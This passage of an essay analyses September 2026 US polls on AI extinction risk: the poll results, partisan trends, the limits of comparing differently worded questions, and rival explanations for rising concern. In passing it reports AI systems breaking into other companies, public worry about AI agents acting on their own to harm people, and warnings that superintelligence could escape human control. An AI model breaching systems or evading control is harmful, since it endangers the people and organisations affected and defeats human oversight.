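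The software engineer Bryan Cantrill objects to the fear itself. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) recalls that in his first year at university, he and some friends ran into a room full of humanities students and shouted that a computer virus was spreading through their machines. People screamed, pulled out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters couldn't stop the panic. He argues that the public has to trust experts to some extent, and that fear spread by experts travels much more readily than any evidence that follows.

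His story shows how hard it is to withdraw a frightening claim, which is a good reason to be careful before making one. But Cantrill knew there was no virus. If someone sincerely believes there is a 10 percent chance that everybody will die, keeping quiet would be irresponsible too. The disagreement is mostly about whether the belief is reasonable, and complaints about its effect on the audience can't settle that.

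### What the September polls found

Politico, CBS News, the Economist and Quinnipiac University published polls about AI within two weeks of one another. CBS News reported its results in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and YouGov reported the Economist poll's results in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Poll | Date | What it measured | Result |
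| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico (over 2,000 adults) | published 16 September | chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds at least "moderate"; 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
| CBS News | published 18 September | worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | most worry |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | share calling AI's risks "very serious" | 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
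| Quinnipiac (adults nationwide) | published 30 September | concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

A person can see a moderate chance of disaster without feeling much about it, though Landymore's headline describes most Americans as "terrified". In June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

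When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Coxon and Hubinger had mainly warned about superintelligence escaping human control, but their warnings didn't make that the leading fear.

Support for stopping AI development depended on the options a poll offered. In Politico's poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Amodei's proposal was therefore close to what the largest group already preferred. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said companies should have to meet independent safety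 standards even if this slowed them down.

### Before and after

The September results are striking, but a single poll can't show a change in opinion. To measure one fairly, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words. Comparing Jain's 27 percent in June with Politico's two-thirds suggests that belief in extinction more than doubled in three months, while comparing the same 27 percent with the 17 percent who were "almost certain" suggests that it fell by more than a third. Neither comparison is meaningful, because "likely", "moderate" and "almost certain" are different answers to different questions.

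YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was 44 percent among conservatives.

This trend covers three years, so it can't show how much of the change came in September. Some of the partisan division was older. By March 2026, YouGov had found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. The wording is also ambiguous, since people may say they are "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely or because they think it would be terrible.

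Still, the trend suggests that warnings affect different groups differently. Conservatives heard three years of warnings, saw AI improve enormously, and were no more concerned at the end. Perhaps people increasingly take their view of AI from their party, as they do on many other subjects. But the parties are closer on some questions. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60 percent of Trump voters, even though Trump was calling the idea a hoax.

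Quinnipiac repeated a question over a shorter period, from March to late September. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent thought it would do more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of the episode, and it shows almost no effect. But the question was about daily life, and someone who uses AI to plan meals could become convinced that it might kill everyone in 2035 and still expect it to be helpful this year.

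### What else was happening

Even a perfectly timed poll would have had trouble isolating the effect of the leaders' words. The public learned about AI systems breaking into other companies in July and August. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic reported that it had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Congressional elections were two months away, and candidates had their own reasons to talk about AI. Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centers. In research done before Coxon's post, Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026.

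These causes also affected one another. Coxon's warning might have attracted little attention without the break-ins, and the break-ins might have seemed like a technical story without people such as Hubinger explaining what they could lead to. In the summer's focus groups, an account of the Hugging Face hack worked much better than a list of famous men who were worried, which suggests that the incidents may have had more effect than the speeches. Comparing people who had read about Coxon with people who hadn't wouldn't isolate the effect of his warning, since the readers probably already followed AI more closely.

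Britain offers a rough check on how much the American congressional campaign can explain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings. Britons had no congressional elections, so if their worry rose that month, the campaign can't explain all of it. But the break-ins and the news coverage also reached Britons, so a rise wouldn't show that the leaders' words caused it.

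The September polls also don't show whether the concern lasted. To find out, pollsters would have to repeat Politico's or Quinnipiac's question about human survival in the same words, preferably in a month without dramatic AI news. Polling from the earlier wave of warnings suggests that alarm doesn't necessarily grow. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults its question about the end of the human race on 3 April 2023, and 46 percent chose one of the two most concerned answers. The extinction statement followed at the end of May. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figure was 43 percent.
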